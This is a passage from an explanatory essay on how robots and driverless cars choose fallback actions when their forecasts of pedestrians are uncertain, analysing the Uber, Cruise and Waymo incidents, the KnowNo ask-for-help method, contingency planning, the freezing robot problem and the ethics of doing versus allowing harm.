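Wrong labels needn't have been fatal, since a car should avoid a moving object whatever it is. But each time the label changed, the system stopped using its record of where she had been. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build a new record, the system assumed she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Both forecasts were wrong because she was walking steadily across the road into the car's path.

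The response rule then made things worse by holding back the brakes for one second after the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 s before impact. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was meant to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. After the delay, avoiding Herzberg would still have required harder braking than the system allowed. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

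The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, braking that hard as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have stopped the car in about 21 m, and it had about 22 m left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber's system hadn't switched it off. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but its results fit the rough calculation.

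Much gentler braking would have been enough 3.9 s before impact. The car was then 74 m away and could have stopped in that distance by braking at 2.7 m/s², well under half of the system's limit of 7 m/s². The label had already changed twice, which was a good reason to distrust the forecast and slow down. Uber claimed that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

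Uber relied on the operator as its last fallback, but she was looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The one-second delay made sense only if she was watching the road, yet the system did not alert her when the delay began.

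### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 6 m with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) explains that Quinn Emanuel focused on regulatory compliance and who knew what, while Exponent analysed the technical causes. The public version of Exponent's report has many passages removed.

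Exponent found that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting her. It would have had to start braking 0.78 s before contact, just as she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 s before. The prediction error came earlier, when the system predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that suggested they might collide, but checked only whether either path would cross the car's own. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might throw her into the car's lane.

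Just before contact, the laser sensors used by the collision detector detected only her raised leg. The system wrongly placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it, and therefore recorded a side impact.

The response rule required an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact like this one it required the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system rejected the spot and drove on. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have continued without investigating.

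The rule relied too heavily on one uncertain measurement. Suppose staying in the lane has an expected harm of 0.5, because another car might hit this one from behind, and dragging somebody has a harm of 10. Pulling over is then right only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 5%. The side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system neither classified nor tracked them after the impact.

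A fault monitor finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the system treated this as a malfunction 5.8 s after contact. Cruise ranked malfunctions by how well the car could still drive, with responses ranging from finishing its shift to stopping at once in its lane. That ranking is sensible for most faults, but it doesn't depend on whether somebody is under the car.

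Quartey develops robot skills that predict both a movement and its effects, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan if something goes wrong. A similar check could have stopped the Cruise car sooner, since its traction control had already reacted 3.8 s after contact.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a later collision with a better outcome. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from between stopped vehicles. The car braked from 17 mph before the impact and stopped in its lane almost immediately afterwards. It moved to the kerb only after a remote worker had called the emergency services and sent it directions. The girl had minor injuries and had already walked to the kerb, so pulling over at once might also have been harmless. Because it waited, the car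 didn't have to rely on a forecast that it would be.

### Asking a person

Asking a person can replace a bad forecast with a good one, but only if the person answers correctly and in time. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

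Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. But the car had been right to stop, and the remote worker's answer made it pass the bus illegally. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed both 2026 cases as ongoing in April, so the board's accounts of them are preliminary.

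The best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask for help is KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). A language model lists several next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every step with a probability above a cut-off, which the designers set by applying conformal prediction to earlier cases with known answers. If exactly one step is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

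In one example of the KnowNo method, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Both bowls remain possible choices, so the robot asks which one the person means. Across several kinds of task, KnowNo reached the success rates its users had set while needing 10–24% less help than the methods it was compared with.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average. It also assumes that the language model has a correct description of the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person chooses correctly, which did not happen in Austin.

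KnowNo also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the cut-off is 15% and the model gives "stand still" a probability of 90% and "bump her" 10%. Only "stand still" is above the cut-off, so the robot doesn't ask, although a 10% chance of a fall has an expected harm of 1. If asking a question counts as a harm of 0.1, it is worth asking when the answer is reliable.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce unnecessary questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2024) give the language model explanations of similar earlier cases before it judges the options. James Mullen and Dinesh Manocha (2024) add an estimate of whether each step is physically possible. In their tests with a real robot, this cut requests for help by more than a third at a 70% success rate. Both methods help the robot decide when to ask, but they don't make the person's answer more reliable.

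### Keeping several plans open

A robot that can't tell what somebody will do can often postpone its choice by contingency planning, in which the plans for each possible intention share the same beginning. Mustafa and colleagues give the usual formula for the total cost that the planner minimises:

cost = *J*<sub>shared</sub> + Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *J*<sub>i</sub>

Here *J*<sub>shared</sub> is the cost of the common beginning, *J*<sub>i</sub> is the cost of the rest of the plan if the person has intention *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of that intention. The common beginning has to be safe for every intention considered, but each later part only has to be safe for its own intention. The car can therefore drive less cautiously than if one entire plan had to be safe for every intention.

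The robot needs half a second to decide and four seconds to reach the woman's path. If it first drives halfway without getting in her way, it can postpone the decision until 2.5 s before she reaches the edge of the hole. By then the error bound has fallen from 0.09 to 0.05, so the decision is still unclear only if the forecast is between 0.35 and 0.45.

This works only if she reveals her intention before the robot has to choose. Suppose she has a 50% chance of falling. Bumping her immediately has an expected harm of 4. Waiting lowers the expected harm to 2.5 if the robot then identifies her intention correctly 90% of the time. At 60%, the expected harm is 4 again, so waiting gains nothing. Mustafa and colleagues warn that prediction models often produce poor probabilities.

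### Slowing down and freezing

Slowing down is a good fallback when the robot is the source of the danger. At half the speed, a car needs about a quarter of the distance to brake, and it has more time to improve its forecasts. But near the hole, slowing down would make the robot late for a rescue. Slowing down can also be dangerous on a fast road, where the driver behind may not expect it.

A robot that slows down whenever it is uncertain may eventually stop altogether. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a crowd, people could soon be anywhere on the floor, so the planner rejects every path.

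Small uncertainties can add up to rule out a path. Suppose a robot rejects any path with more than a 5% chance of a collision. If six people near a path each add an independent 1% chance, the total is 5.9%, and the robot rejects the path. Standing still may also fail this test, because someone 2 m away could walk into the robot in 1.4 s. Designers who treat stopping as automatically safe exempt it from the test they apply to every other action.

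More accurate forecasts of each person's path may not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Trautman and Krause argued that there may be no free path unless people make room, as they do for one another. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the forecast includes people stepping aside. In later trials in a university cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues (2015) found that a planner that didn't account for this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner that did. The risk is that the robot will expect room from people who haven't seen it or can't get out of the way.

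The freezing problem is also a reason to compare risks instead of giving each action a fixed limit. Suppose those six people are between the robot and the woman, who has a 90% chance of falling. Crossing the crowd to reach her has an expected harm of about 4.2 (4 from the bump and 0.2 from the crossing), while standing still has an expected harm of 9. With the 5% limit, the robot would stand still despite the greater expected harm.

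### The options near the hole

We can compare these fallbacks by calculating the expected harm of each one at different possible probabilities of a fall. A useful fallback should do fairly well at every probability, because the robot doesn't know which is correct.

| What the robot does | 20% chance of a fall | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Bumps her at once | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
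| Drives halfway, then decides | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Asks a remote worker | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Shouts, then stands still | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Shouts, drives halfway, then decides | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The table assumes that the robot's later decision and the worker's answer are each right 90% of the time. One time in five, the worker doesn't answer in time, and the robot then bumps her. A shout has a harm of 0.2 and stops 80% of the people who would otherwise fall.

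Both options that include a shout are better than all the others in every column, so the robot can choose to shout without a good forecast. This ranking depends on her hearing the shout. If she is wearing headphones and has a 50% chance of falling, shouting and standing still has an expected harm of 5.2, while shouting and then keeping both plans open has 2.7. The second option is better when the robot doesn't know whether she can hear, because it adds little expected harm if the shout works and still allows a rescue if it doesn't.

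### More evidence for acting than for holding back

Many people would want a robot to be surer of its forecast before it knocks into somebody than before it leaves them alone. Philosophers have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. In an example from Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people may leave another person to die on the way, but must not run over somebody trapped on the road.

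There are also practical reasons to hold back when the forecast is unreliable. A robot can usually predict how people walk undisturbed better than it can predict the effects of bumping them. If it holds back now, it can often intervene later, but it can't undo a bump. And if thousands of robots share one faulty model, they could all start hitting people who are in no danger.

The reply is that failing to act can also kill. James Rachels (1975) imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels argued that the second man is no better than the first. His example is less useful for a robot, because the men may seem equally bad only because both want the boy dead. But a fall injures the woman just as badly whether the robot pushed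 her or failed to stop her.

Foot's example doesn't fit the case of the hole very well either. The driver in her example would kill one person to save others, whereas the robot bumps the woman for her own sake. If the woman's chance of falling is high enough, she would presumably want the robot to bump her. The argument for holding back would be much stronger if the robot had to knock over a bystander to reach her.

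The practical arguments are good reasons for caution, but a designer can already account for them in the expected harm. If there is a 10% chance that a bump knocks her into the hole, the bump's expected harm rises from 4 to 4.6, and the threshold for intervening rises from 0.4 to 0.46. The table above includes the value of waiting. A designer who includes these risks and then demands extra evidence because of them counts them twice.

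Someone who still thinks that causing harm is worse in itself can give more weight to harm the robot causes. If harm from a bump counts one and a half times, the threshold becomes 0.6. If 100 people each had a 59% chance of falling, the robot would let about 59 of them fall to spare all 100 a bump. If harm from a bump counts two and a half times or more, the robot never bumps anybody, even to prevent a certain fall. A small extra weight is defensible, but anyone who proposes one should say how many falls they would accept to avoid causing bumps.

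This extra weight can't justify the delay in Tempe. Uber required more evidence for braking than for continuing, but a car that continues towards a pedestrian at 43 mph is causing harm rather than allowing it. On Foot's view, this was a reason to brake. In San Francisco, the fallback action, pulling over, caused the harm. Because a robot's default action can be its most dangerous one, a designer has to consider what each option would do to people.
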